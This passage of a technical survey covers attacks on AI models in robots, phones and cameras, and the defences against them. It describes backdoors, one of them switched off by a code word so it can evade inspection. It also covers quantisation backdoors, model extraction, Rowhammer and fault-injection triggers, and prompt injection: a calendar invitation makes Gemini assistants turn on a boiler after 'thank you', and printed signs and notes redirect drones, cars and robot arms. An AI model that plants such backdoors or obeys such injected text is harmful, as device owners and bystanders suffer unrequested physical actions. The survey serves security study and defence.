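A backdoor is easier to notice if it reacts every time its trigger appears. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) therefore trained models with a backdoor that an instruction can suppress. In their self-suppressing design, a robot arm misbehaves only if its joint readings contain the trigger and the instruction ends with a particular code word. If the instruction ends with a different code word, the arm moves normally even when the trigger is present. A multi-trigger version also requires a pattern in the camera image. An attacker could, for example, use the suppressing word during an inspection.

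The two designs succeeded in 63% to 71% of cases, and the suppressing word reduced this to zero. The researchers tested the model on 100 recorded frames, not on a robot, and counted a success if its first predicted movement was close enough to the attacker's. In training, they fed the false joint readings into the model whatever the arm's real position was, so it is unclear whether moving an arm into that position would work. They also filmed a physical arm, but they had scripted its movements by hand to illustrate the idea. When they adapted the designs to a larger model and a simulator benchmark, success fell to between 24% and 50%.

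Suppression also made the attack harder to detect, at least with one method. An Isolation Forest, which looks for outliers, flagged 96% to 98% of the triggered outputs from a reproduction of State Backdoor. It flagged only 1% to 18% for the two new designs, because their false movements were much closer to normal ones. Two other detectors still flagged both designs on the same data. One compares the distribution of movements with and without the trigger, and the other repeats a triggered input to see whether the false movement returns.

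In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) use a dense patch of small stones on the floor to trigger a backdoor. Their simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, uses a vision-language model to decide where to walk next. When the robot crosses the stones, the pressure on its feet changes in a characteristic way, and the backdoored model steers it toward a blue cylinder that represents a person. The attack works with an ordinary instruction and doesn't require anything suspicious in the camera's view.

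Robots also stumble for harmless reasons, so the team recorded collisions, wall contact and sudden stops and trained the model to behave normally in those cases. The model chose the attacker's destination for 61 of 80 stored inputs from the stone patch (76.25%) and for 6 of 80 inputs from harmless bumps (7.5%). The success rate for a complete crossing could be higher, since the robot consults the model several times on the way. False alarms could also become more likely over repeated bumps. If each harmless bump has a 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, independently of the others, the chance that ten bumps activate it at least once is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or 54%. Ordinary testing might well reveal the backdoor, because testers could see the robot walk towards people after touching a wall.

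The attacks on robots compare as follows:

| Source | Trigger | Counted as success | Simulation or stored data | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Starting position | Task failed | 43.2–90.1% | 89.5–98.3% |
| Li and colleagues, TabVLA | Mark or object in view | Gripper opened | About 94% | 20% |
| Li and colleagues, BackdoorVLA | Object and phrase | Arm completed the attacker's sequence | 48% | 50% |
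| An and colleagues | Everyday object or its state | Task failed | 57.8–100% | Example cases, no rate |
| Zhan and colleagues | Household object | Robot carried out the attacker's plan | Up to 80% | Not tested |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Joint readings and code word, with or without a camera pattern | First predicted movement matched | 63–71% | Scripted demonstration |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stones underfoot | Model chose the attacker's destination | 76.25% | Not tested |

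### Backdoors in converted models and phone apps

Quantisation can activate a backdoor because different weights round to the same value. With a step size of 0.01, every weight between 0.365 and 0.375 becomes 0.37 on the device. An attacker can first train a model that misbehaves when quantised and note the range in which each weight still rounds to the same value. They then retrain the full-precision version to behave well while keeping each weight within its range. Anyone who tests the full-precision version finds a harmless model, but quantising it restores the harmful behaviour.

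Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this method on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion is a promising defence, because many of them then round differently. This takes little compute, but too much noise makes the model worse. Developers can also test the quantised copy itself, which exposes a model that always misbehaves once quantised. If the backdoor also needs a rare trigger, the testing formula applies again.

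Finished models in phone apps can be extracted and altered. For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models. They rebuilt trainable versions and, without needing the original training data, retrained those they understood well enough on their own poisoned pictures. They then converted the retrained models back into files that can replace the originals.

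An earlier attack, DeepPayload, adds a separate trigger detector to the model, which can be seen by comparing the structure of the altered file with that of the original. Wei and colleagues' method leaves the structure unchanged, and its success rate was on average 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's. To make the trigger, a second neural network hides a short text in each picture through faint changes that differ from picture to picture.

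The attack still requires the victim to install the altered app, and the picture must pass through the attacker's network before it reaches the model. That is easy when the attacker uploads the picture. Wei and colleagues also imagine a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone, but the faint changes would then have to survive being filmed in a real scene.

### Searching for a trigger and removing it

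Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known method for finding triggers in models that sort pictures into classes. For each possible answer *y′*, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give this answer for almost any picture:

*min over m, Δ of E[ L( F( (1 − m)x + mΔ ), y′ ) ] + λ|m|*

The mask *m* selects the pixels to replace, *Δ* contains their new values, and *|m|* is the size of the patch. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The search requires the model's weights and a set of clean pictures.

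Searching for a trigger works best if the same small patch activates the backdoor in every picture. The triggers of Wei and colleagues differ from picture to picture, so the search could miss them. A robot arm has no short list of possible answers to check, and its starting position isn't in the picture. A developer could search the starting positions instead. Twenty settings for each of six joints give 64 million combinations, but a program with access to the weights can calculate the arm's response without moving it and look for sudden reversals. However, the developer would first have to suspect that the starting position is the trigger, and a code word would make the search much larger.

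Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. Some versions need only the model's inputs and outputs, but they can raise an alarm only when a triggered input arrives. Detection also depends on how unusual the result looks. An and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a robot arm's movements if they end more than 10 centimetres from the target. The filter reduced the success rate of an attack that locks the arm in a fixed pose from 100% to 17.8%, but an attack that makes the arm miss by a small distance still succeeded 82.2% of the time. The filter also needs the target's position, which is easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

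Filtering the instructions helps only if the trigger is in the text. Li and colleagues had a separate language model check instructions for suspicious phrases, which lowered BackdoorVLA's average success from 75.4% to 54.7%. They also put a protective sentence in front of every instruction, which stopped the attack entirely but also kept the robot from completing any normal tasks.

Defenders can prune a network by removing parts that may contain the backdoor. They need the weights, and some clean data to check that the model still works. Guo and colleagues removed up to 10% of the network, and their attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They did not prune further because the robot's normal performance was already declining.

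Retraining on clean data needs more computing power and a supply of trustworthy recordings. An and colleagues retrained two backdoored models for 10,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, the attack's success rate had hardly changed. By the end, it had fallen from 100% to 67.7% in one test suite and from 73.3% to 55.6% in the other, while normal performance stayed the same. So a company that briefly adapts a downloaded model to its own robot can't assume this removes a backdoor. It also can't measure whether retraining has worked unless it knows the trigger.

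### Records of a model's origin

A record of origin lists the base model, the data and its suppliers, the people who trained the model, and the tools used to convert it. To be useful, the record should include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. A signature can protect the record against later changes. Only the manufacturer and its suppliers can create it, so an owner has to rely on them or on an auditor with access.

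The record can reveal a base model from an unknown publisher or a file that someone swapped after testing, but not whether the listed data is clean. If a trusted supplier delivers poisoned recordings, the record will still list the supplier and the recordings correctly. An auditor could repeat the training from the listed files, which is realistic for a few hundred robot demonstrations but very expensive for a large base model. If the recordings were poisoned, this would also reproduce the backdoor.

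Guo and colleagues propose a way to check part of such a record. The owner of a data set plants a harmless version of the researchers' backdoor in it, so that a model trained on the data reacts to a secret starting position. In tests with five data sets, the correct position ranked first among the candidates in 97.3% of cases on average. The check could show that a manufacturer used data missing from its record. But the secret position is itself a hidden trigger, and anyone who learns it can make the robot perform the planted behaviour.

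Records are probably most useful after someone finds a backdoor. A manufacturer that knows which products use the same base model or recordings can warn their owners and replace the model before the trigger appears elsewhere. Without records, it would have to test every product for a trigger that its earlier tests missed.

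## Copying and altering an installed model

An attacker who has copied the model from one purchased device can prepare an attack on all identical units without touching those units, so their owners get no warning. Altering the model on somebody else's device is harder because the attacker needs some access to that device, whether to replace a file, flip bits in memory or disturb the chip while it computes.

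### Getting the model out

A model is easiest to find in the device's storage. Many phone apps keep their models as ordinary files with recognisable extensions, and Huang and colleagues describe tools that search unpacked apps for these files. Encryption stops such a search, but the device must decrypt the model to run it, and other tools can then copy it from memory.

The same approach works on a home camera but takes more effort. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined cheap Wyze cameras for the security firm HiddenLayer. They found the person-detection model inside a program library, in a proprietary format, and wrote a small program to decode its layers. They also removed the flash memory chips from two of the cameras and read their contents.

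The team could then feed their own pictures to a camera and read its confidence scores, which the owner never sees. The camera sends an alert only if its score for a person is above 0.5. When somebody held a photograph of a car in front of them, the camera detected a vehicle and no person. A photograph of a dog lowered the score for a person to 0.45, just enough to prevent an alert. Small changes in distance or angle spoiled the effect, so the team didn't consider these pictures practical for an attack. But a burglar could run similar experiments on their own camera until something worked.

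Attackers can also use a side-channel attack, which measures a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions as they vary with the numbers it processes. *Kraken* (2026) covers electromagnetic attacks on neural networks, both close to the chip and from further away. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) is more sceptical about how much such measurements can recover. It reports that no earlier attack was known to have extracted the weights of every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, such as a smart camera or a drone. It also found that extracting weights involves difficulties that don't arise with cryptographic keys. For example, a model can have millions of weights, while a key may have only 128 bits.

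An attacker who knows a model's structure can train a similar one, so partial information may still be useful. TPUXtract, an attack cited in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), recovers settings such as the type and size of each layer. The paper proposes a way to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's small AI accelerators.

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without opening the device. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) sent many inputs to a model and trained a substitute on its answers. The substitute recognised 90% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.3% for the original. When choosing between three hand gestures, the substitute was right 69.2% of the time and the original 92.4%. Encrypting the model file doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the device still gives out the answers.

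### Preparing an attack on an identical unit

A model file from a phone can usually produce answers but can't calculate how each pixel affects them, and a white-box attack needs that calculation. Huang and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converts such files back into a form that can do it.

Shah and colleagues tested whether misleading inputs prepared on a powerful computer also work on small devices. They changed each input value by the same amount, in whichever direction increased the model's error:

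*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)*

Here *x* is the original input, *J* is the model's error, and *∇J* shows how the error changes with each input value. The strength *ε* sets how much the input is altered. At a strength of 0.31, the model misread 67.9% of digits on both the computer and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Gesture results on the ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 kilobytes of memory, also matched those from the computer. Converting the models to a smaller format therefore gave no protection.

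The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, a change of 0.31 is easy to see. The team also fed the altered data straight into the models, so the tests don't show whether a printed pattern would still work when the view or light changes.

### Giving each device a different model

Manufacturers could make copying less useful by installing a slightly different model on each unit. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called VeilNN. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, splits or merges layers, and changes the weights a little.

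The method breaks the weights *W* of a layer down into

*W = UΣVᵀ*

where *Σ* lists how strongly the layer responds in each of its main directions, and *U* and *V* describe those directions. Each device gets its own small changes to *Σ*. If two devices end up with *Σ₁* and *Σ₂*, the paper limits the success rate of an attack carried from one to the other to *κ cos θ*, with

*cos θ = tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √( tr(Σ₁²) · tr(Σ₂²) )*

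Here *θ* is the angle between the two models' most vulnerable directions, *κ* depends on the task, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

This limit explains little of the protection, because its derivation assumes small changes. If no value in *Σ* changes by more than 10%, *cos θ* cannot fall below 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, so the limit drops by at most about 2%. Any protection beyond that probably comes from larger changes to the weights or from the altered structure.

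In tests on standard image datasets, attacks prepared on one device's version succeeded on other versions 45.51% of the time. An attacker who had the manufacturer's original model succeeded 80.03% of the time, so a leak of that model would undo much of the protection. Across five attack methods, VeilNN stopped 49.19% of attacks on average. The paper also calls this figure a reduction in attack success, which is correct only if every attack would otherwise have succeeded.

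Existing defences stopped fewer attacks than VeilNN when the attacker had an identical model. Adversarial training stopped none, and adding randomness to the network stopped at most 5.19%. Retraining a separate model for each device stopped between 30% and 44%, depending on the attack's strength, compared with 35% to 57% for VeilNN.

VeilNN lowered accuracy by 3.29% on average at the recommended settings. The manufacturer would also have to test and sign a separate file for every unit, and an error that a customer reports might not occur on the developers' own device. An attacker could buy several units and look for an input that deceives all of them, much as pattern designers average over many viewing angles. Zhang and colleagues note that comparing several devices could help an attacker reconstruct the original, and they alter the layers partly to prevent this. Still, an attacker who can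 afford only one camera would no longer know in advance whether an attack will work on a neighbour's.

### Replacing files on a home camera

An attacker needs write access to a device's storage to alter its files. The HiddenLayer team gained full control of their own Wyze V3 Pro camera through a flaw in its set-up process. Wyze fixed the flaw in January 2024, but the V4, released that March, had it too. Wyze fixed the V4 after the team reported the problem.

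With full control, the researchers could alter the camera's detections without changing any weights, because it kept its confidence thresholds and labels in two separate settings files. They suppressed detections by changing the thresholds and made the camera report a person as a package by changing the labels. The live picture would probably look normal to the owner, who might notice only that alerts about people had stopped.

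Attackers can also change the model's weights. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, which rewrites selected weights without training and can make a model less accurate or give it a backdoor. Another attack in their survey alters the preprocessing instead of the model, for instance by rotating every picture before the model receives it. A check of the weights alone would miss that change, as well as the new thresholds in the camera. An attacker could make any of these changes remotely by taking over the manufacturer's update server.

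### Flipping bits in memory

Changing a single stored bit can have a large or a small effect, depending on its position. Suppose a quantised model uses a scale *s* of 0.01 and a zero point *z* of 0, and stores a weight as the signed 8-bit integer 20, which means 0.20. In binary, this integer is 00010100. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives

*20 − 128 = −108*

and the weight becomes −1.08. Flipping the lowest bit would have produced 21, or 0.21, which would hardly matter. If the model stored the same weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the top bit of the exponent would turn 0.20 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Quantisation therefore limits the damage from one flip, though −1.08 may be enough to change an answer.

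Rowhammer flips such bits using software alone. Ordinary working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses some rows of memory very rapidly can make cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. The program doesn't need permission to change the model, but it must run on the victim's device, for example as part of a malicious app. Small chips that use only static memory, such as the ESP32's built-in 520 kilobytes, don't have this weakness.

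Researchers have used Rowhammer to give models a backdoor after installation. Early designs required up to about 100 bit flips, and a more recent one requires a single flip in a model with full-precision weights. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), even the single-flip attack can fail, because the chosen bit may not flip on a given memory chip. Rowhammer also flips other bits nearby, and one unintended flip in a floating-point weight can ruin the model. The paper calls earlier attacks unreliable because their published results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device.

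A rough calculation illustrates the problem. A memory page of 4,096 bytes has 32,768 bit positions, and a weak cell usually flips in only one direction. Suppose a memory module has 10,000 weak cells, spread evenly over all positions and both directions. The chance that at least one of them matches the flip an attacker needs is

*1 − (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%*

A backdoor that requires two particular flips in the same page would be far less likely to work.

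In *BridgeHammer* (2026), the attacker reverses the usual order by first testing the memory to find which bits flip reliably, then designing a backdoor that consists of exactly those flips. The attack targets memory shared by a computer's main processor and its built-in graphics unit. Its access patterns bypass a protection in the tested DDR4 modules that is meant to refresh rows at risk of bit flips.

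Weak cells differ from one memory module to another, so this attack doesn't transfer between identical products the way a copied model does. The attacker would have to profile the victim's own memory. However, the flips affect only the copy of the model in working memory. The stored file stays intact and a restart normally loads a clean copy, so an investigator has little to find.

### An electromagnetic pulse as a trigger

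A voltage drop, an irregular clock signal, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can cause a fault in a chip, making it skip an instruction or compute a wrong number. In most published fault attacks on neural networks, the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes LATCH, an attack that allows this choice by combining a fault with a backdoor. Somebody tampers with the model before installation so that it reacts to one unusual number in its internal calculations. Later, a pulse fired at the chip produces this number. The camera image contains no trigger, and a single pulse doesn't affect the performance of a clean model.

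The researchers attacked an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, on a development board with a probe held just above the chip. The models classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and small photographs from CIFAR-10. In the attacks on the networks' layers, a well-timed pulse changed one byte of an intermediate result to 127, the highest value a signed byte can hold.

| Disturbed operation | Pictures | Pulses that caused the intended fault | Attacker's answer after that fault |
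|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | MNIST | 34.3% | 100% |
| First layer | MNIST | 20.2% | 100% |
| Second layer | MNIST | 17.8% | 100% |
| One instruction in the second layer | MNIST | 13.0% | 100% |
| Second layer | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 100% |

The 100% in the last column counts only pulses that caused the right fault, but an attacker can keep trying. At 13% per pulse, the chance of at least one success in ten pulses is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, close to the 76% the team measured. At 5.8% per pulse, the chance is 45%.

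Repeated attempts could work against a door lock that opens after a single match. They are much less suitable for hiding a burglar from a camera, because the attack must succeed in almost every frame.

The team also briefly short-circuited the chip's power supply. This caused the intended fault in 99.9% to 100% of attempts on the layers and 32.2% of attempts on the input, but the attacker has to connect equipment to the board.

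LATCH therefore requires both a prepared model and physical access to the device. In the tests, the researchers also added a signal to the program to mark when the target operation began. Without it, an attacker would have to work out the timing, perhaps from the chip's emissions, which Hommes and colleagues consider harder but feasible. Someone with physical access to a security camera could also cover the lens, so LATCH would be more useful to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer and no visible sign of tampering.

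The team tried four methods of backdoor detection, including Neural Cleanse. On MNIST, all four found a backdoor whose trigger was in the picture, but only one found the backdoor in the second layer. On CIFAR-10, three found the backdoor with the trigger in the picture, and none found the one in the second layer. One method detected the second-layer backdoor when the testers injected the fault themselves, but it then also wrongly rejected nearly all other inputs. In practice, a tester would have to guess which fault to inject and where.

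### Checking the model

In secure boot, a small program built into the chip verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after it. Secure boot doesn't protect files outside this chain of checks. The Wyze V3 camera, for example, stored its detection files in a temporary folder and downloaded them if they were missing, so checking only the firmware wouldn't cover them. Secure boot also accepts genuine software with security flaws, such as the Wyze V4's firmware.

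Encrypting the model file makes it harder to copy, while a signature or another form of authentication reveals changes. A manufacturer needs both, with a different encryption key for each device. Wyze encrypted its cameras' log files with the same key on every camera model that researchers checked, so anyone who extracted the key from one camera could read the logs of the others.

Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which ties a phone model to its app and verifies a fingerprint of the model before running it. The automatic protection worked for 37 of 43 apps. Because the check runs on the phone, someone with enough control of the phone can remove it. MMGuard is therefore better at protecting the phone's owner from a swapped model file than at protecting the manufacturer from the owner.

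A check at start-up can't detect a bit that flips an hour later, but the device could repeat the check while it runs. At one byte per weight, openpilot's Cinque model is 382 megabytes, which takes about 0.2 seconds to read at 2 gigabytes a second. Repeating the check once a minute would use only 0.3% of the time, but an altered model could run for almost a minute before the next check, which is far too long in a car.

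Error-correcting memory works continuously. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects one flipped bit in each group and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. Cojocar and colleagues showed in 2019 that Rowhammer can exploit this weakness. None of these checks would detect the pulse in LATCH, because it disturbs a calculation and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

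### Computing twice

A chip can detect many faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of a value *x* by adding a random number *r* and subtracting it again:

*x = (x + r) − r*

The chip does this twice with different random numbers and raises an alarm if the results differ. It also reads the stored value back to check it. In 500 attempts against this version, 21.4% of the pulses set off the alarm and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

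Two faults can defeat the check if they corrupt both calculations in the same way. Causing both faults required two strong pulses within 400 nanoseconds, but the team's equipment needed at least 800 nanoseconds to recover between pulses. Another commercial device can fire pulses 10 nanoseconds apart, so the check may not stop a better-equipped attacker.

The slowdown is acceptable for copying a few values but not for running a whole network. Protecting the multiplication instruction, which performs most of the network's computation, takes ten instructions instead of one. The team expects this to slow the model almost tenfold, so a camera that analyses 20 frames a second might manage only two or three. Protecting only the final decision would not stop LATCH, because it disturbs an earlier step and the later steps would then run correctly on a wrong number.

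### Obfuscation and isolation

Obfuscation makes a model file hard to understand, for example by renaming its parts, adding unnecessary layers or hiding the weights in program code. It gives owners little direct protection, but it delays attackers who want to study a purchased unit. The device must still compute the right answers, so attackers can recover information by watching it run, and obfuscation doesn't affect those who only query it.

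A trusted execution environment offers stronger protection because it keeps the model isolated even if an attacker controls the operating system. Its memory is usually small, and it often can't use the graphics unit or AI accelerator securely. Some designs load a model into it one slice at a time. Others change the system software so that the accelerator can work in isolation too.

The measured costs of several protections differ widely, and the figures come from different devices and models. All except the last row are from Huang and colleagues:

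| Protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint check at start-up (MMGuard) | 449 milliseconds on average |
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | About 1% more delay, about 20% more working memory, files 3.2–59.8 MB larger |
| Stronger obfuscation (DynaMO) | 28.1% more working memory |
| Whole language model in isolation (TZ-LLM) | First output 5.2–28.3% later, further output 1.3–4.9% slower |
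| Repeated multiplication (Hommes and colleagues) | Ten instructions instead of one |

For its extra memory, DynaMO reduced the share of weights that attackers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%.

Even a fully isolated model will misread an adversarial pattern, just as an exposed one does. Attackers can also breach the isolation by inducing physical faults. Hommes and colleagues list several attacks that used such faults to extract keys from trusted execution environments or to gain extra privileges.

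Many designs isolate only part of the model, which saves time and uses less secure memory. NNSplitter, for example, keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. Other designs scramble the weights, run most of the calculations on the fast but unprotected graphics processor, and restore the correct results inside the trusted hardware.

An attack called ArrowMatch recovers weights from some of these scrambled models. It works because developers often start from a public model and adjust it only slightly. Suppose two weights in the public model are (3, 4), and the developer's training changes them to (3.1, 3.9). If the scrambling multiplies them by ten, the attacker sees (31, 39). Drawn as arrows, (3, 4) and (31, 39) have very different lengths, but their directions differ by less than 2 degrees. The attacker can match each scrambled arrow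 to the public arrow closest in direction, then use the matches to undo the scrambling.

The same researchers developed a defence, ArrowCloak, which randomises the directions as well. It takes about 46% longer to run than the unscrambled design, and restoring the correct results inside the isolated part accounts for 40.7% of the total time. A manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by training its own model from scratch, leaving the attacker no public weights to compare, but few doorbell makers are likely to pay for that.

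## Assistants and robots that obey planted instructions

If a device takes orders in ordinary language, an attacker can plant an instruction where its model will read it, such as in a message or on a sign. This kind of prompt injection may not require copying or altering the model. On a home assistant or a robot, it can cause a physical action the owner never asked for.

### Why models confuse information with instructions

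Most software keeps commands and data apart. A calendar program stores and displays a meeting's title as text, and unless the program has a flaw, no wording in the title can make it do anything else. A language model receives one sequence of text containing the manufacturer's rules, the owner's request and the material needed to answer it, such as this week's meetings. Markers usually show where each part begins, but the model gives the parts different weight only because it learned to do so from training examples. It may still follow an order in a meeting title, because the order looks much like one from the owner.

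Speech enters the sequence too, so a sentence from a television, or one that people can't hear, can end up next to the owner's. The same is true of writing in a picture. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language model roughly as

*y = G( V(I), T(p) )*

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the written prompt. *V* converts the image and *T* converts the prompt into the same kind of internal numbers, and the language model *G* produces the answer *y* from these numbers. The words on a sign reach *G* in much the same form as the words in the prompt.

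Developers can't train a model to ignore all outside text, because many requests require the model to use it. For example, a user may want the assistant to follow the heating instructions in a landlord's email. A person would consider who wrote the email and whether the writer has authority over the heating, but a model often has little besides the wording to judge by.

### An invitation that turns on the boiler

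In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three assistants that use Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address. They send a calendar invitation with the planted text in its title, and depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar adds the invitation automatically. Users can limit automatic adding to known senders, but this usually doesn't block invitations from a colleague or a jealous partner.

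In these assistants, a main language model plans each task and hands parts of it to agents, smaller components for jobs such as reading the calendar or controlling the home. When the owner asks what is on this week, the calendar agent returns the meeting titles, including the planted one, to the main model. Google had anticipated some of the danger and didn't allow one agent to start another. The planted text gets around this by instructing the main model to wait until the owner uses an everyday phrase, such as "thank you", and then to call the home agent, which turns on the boiler or opens a window.

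Because of the delay, the owner has little reason to connect the boiler with an invitation. Nassi and colleagues point out that someone away from home might not notice for hours or days that a boiler or a light is on. On Android phones, similar invitations opened other apps. One started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's camera, and others opened web pages that revealed the victim's approximate location or meeting titles.

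The paper lists 14 scenarios but describes only 11 as its own experiments, all run on the researchers' accounts. It bases the phishing and self-spreading worm scenarios on related experiments, and cites someone else's demonstration for the disinformation scenario.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They graded the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each scenario and used the worst of the four. For likelihood, they averaged six scores between 0 and 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. An ordinary laptop scored 3, a computing graduate's skills 2, an attack that works at any time 3, knowledge of the victim's email address 2, less than a day's preparation 3, and reliance on a common user request 2. This gives

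*(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5*

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. Only phishing scored lower, because the victim must also type in their details. A matrix then combined impact and likelihood into one rating. The last column below shows the researchers' estimate for an assistant with all the main defences they propose:

| Rating | Scenarios | Estimate with defences |
|---|---|---|
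| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, changing the calendar, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

According to the paper, 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. The 73% would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because the two routes to video streaming in the paper's table were counted separately.

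The likelihood score measures how little an attacker needs, and the paper gives no success rate for any of the attacks. The matrix also rates a very likely attack as high risk even if its impact is only moderate, so controlling someone's lights is grouped with finding out where they are. The 73% figure therefore shows that an attacker could easily achieve many harmful results, but not how often an invitation would have worked on other people's accounts.

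### Google's changes

The team reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says the assistants now require explicit approval for risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one app to another. They also remove suspicious links and use a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with numerous variations and considers the defences robust, but its statement gives no success rates from before or after the changes. Google also calls the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed attacks on assistants in public use.

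The lower ratings in the table don't come from a retest either. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing the full set of defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, months of work and detailed knowledge of the safeguards. Their average then falls to

*(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17*

which is just below the limit of 1.2 for an unlikely attack. If a single graphics processor were enough, the average would be 1.33, and the four critical scenarios would come out as high instead of medium.

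### Signs that redirect drones and cars

An attacker can also instruct a robot directly by holding up a sign. Burbano and colleagues tested this on vision-language models that choose a drone's landing site, decide what a car does next or pick out a particular vehicle from the air. Simpler vision models don't process language, so this attack doesn't work on them.

The attacker knows the task and the vehicle developers' prompt, but not the model's weights. A second language model generates short phrases for a sign, and a program pastes them into pictures and records which ones change the target model's answer. A search then varies the sign's colours. When GPT-4o had to choose between two roofs, optimised colours with a poorly chosen phrase succeeded in 6.3% of cases. Phrases selected in the first step succeeded in 25.5% of cases in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours.

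The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows use new pictures that had played no part in designing the signs:

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
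| Driving, edited street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The paper reports up to 95.5% success in the police-car task in its introduction, but up to 93% overall in its conclusion. The lower figure fits the results table, where the attack on that task succeeded 92.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 92.5% against InternVL on the pictures used to design the sign. On new pictures, the rate against InternVL fell to 66.5%. InternVL also gave the attacker's answer fairly often without any sign, so the sign's effect is smaller than the success rates suggest.

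In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign on the other roof marked it as safe, the drone landed there, among debris, in 92% of runs.

For the physical trials, the team put a second robot car in front of the first and photographed the scene with the first car's camera, in different light and from different positions. They counted how often the model produced a command to proceed towards the obstacle. The printed signs still worked under real lighting and camera distortion. However, the percentages are shares of photographs, not of collisions, and a conventional emergency brake might still have stopped the car.

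GPT-4o had often recognised the danger. In one example, it mentioned the obstacle and a possible collision in its explanation, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, so many bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

In the police-car attack, the attacker puts false police markings on an ordinary car, and the model identifies it as the police car it was looking for. A person could make the same mistake. The attack involves no instruction, so even a perfect separation between information and instructions wouldn't prevent it.

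### Notes on a robot arm's table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested plain printed notes without optimised wording or colours. Three models received overhead photographs of a real workspace and planned how a robot arm should put fruit in a blue basket, but the arm did not carry out the plans. Attack notes on the table were meant to change the destination. They succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused the errors that the attack notes were meant to cause.

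The 1,800 attack trials on each model consisted of 180 combinations of note, command and table layout, each repeated ten times at the setting that makes answers least random. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the 20 notes the team wrote.

Ordinary labels, such as one marking a basket as the default for fruit, never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety system or a software update succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the owner's command. Giving a robot more detailed instructions can make it easier to mislead. When the command only named a basket, notes with a new sorting rule had no effect, but when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, such notes succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini.

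In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. The models had read it and followed it instead of the owner's command. Qwen's lower rate may be due to overlooking the notes rather than judging them better, since its explanation didn't mention the note in about 80% of the trials where the attack failed. A larger or more striking note might work on it.

### A trigger word for a kitchen robot

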